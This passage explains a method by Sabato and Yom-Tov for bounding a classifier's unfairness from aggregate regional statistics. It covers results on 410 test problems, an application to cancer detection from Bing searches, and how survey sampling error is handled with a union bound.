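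In tests on 410 prediction problems where the true unfairness was known, the median lower bound was 48% of it for linear models and 23% for decision trees. The method works best with many regions, because each one adds a constraint. With only two regions, some pair of error rates usually fits both, so the model could be fair. On a standard income dataset divided by sex, one model had an unfairness of 5.1% and an error rate of 16.2%, but the lower bounds were only 0.5% and 2.7%.

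Sabato and Yom-Tov also applied the method to a system that identified cancer patients from searches on Bing, such as "I have" followed by the name of a cancer. They had no medical records for the users, so they compared the number of people identified in each US state with official cancer rates. Unfairness, as a proportion of all true cases, was at least 12% for breast cancer and 35% for stomach cancer. The researchers could therefore identify unpromising versions before collecting individual data.

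Published figures are often estimates, which adds sampling error to the uncertainty that comes from not having individual records. Suppose surveys of the left region show that at least 48% of people are predicted positive and at most 32% are truly positive, each with 97.5% confidence. By the union bound, the error rate there is at least 16% with 95% confidence. Larger surveys could raise this bound to 20%, but only individual records or further assumptions could raise it higher.
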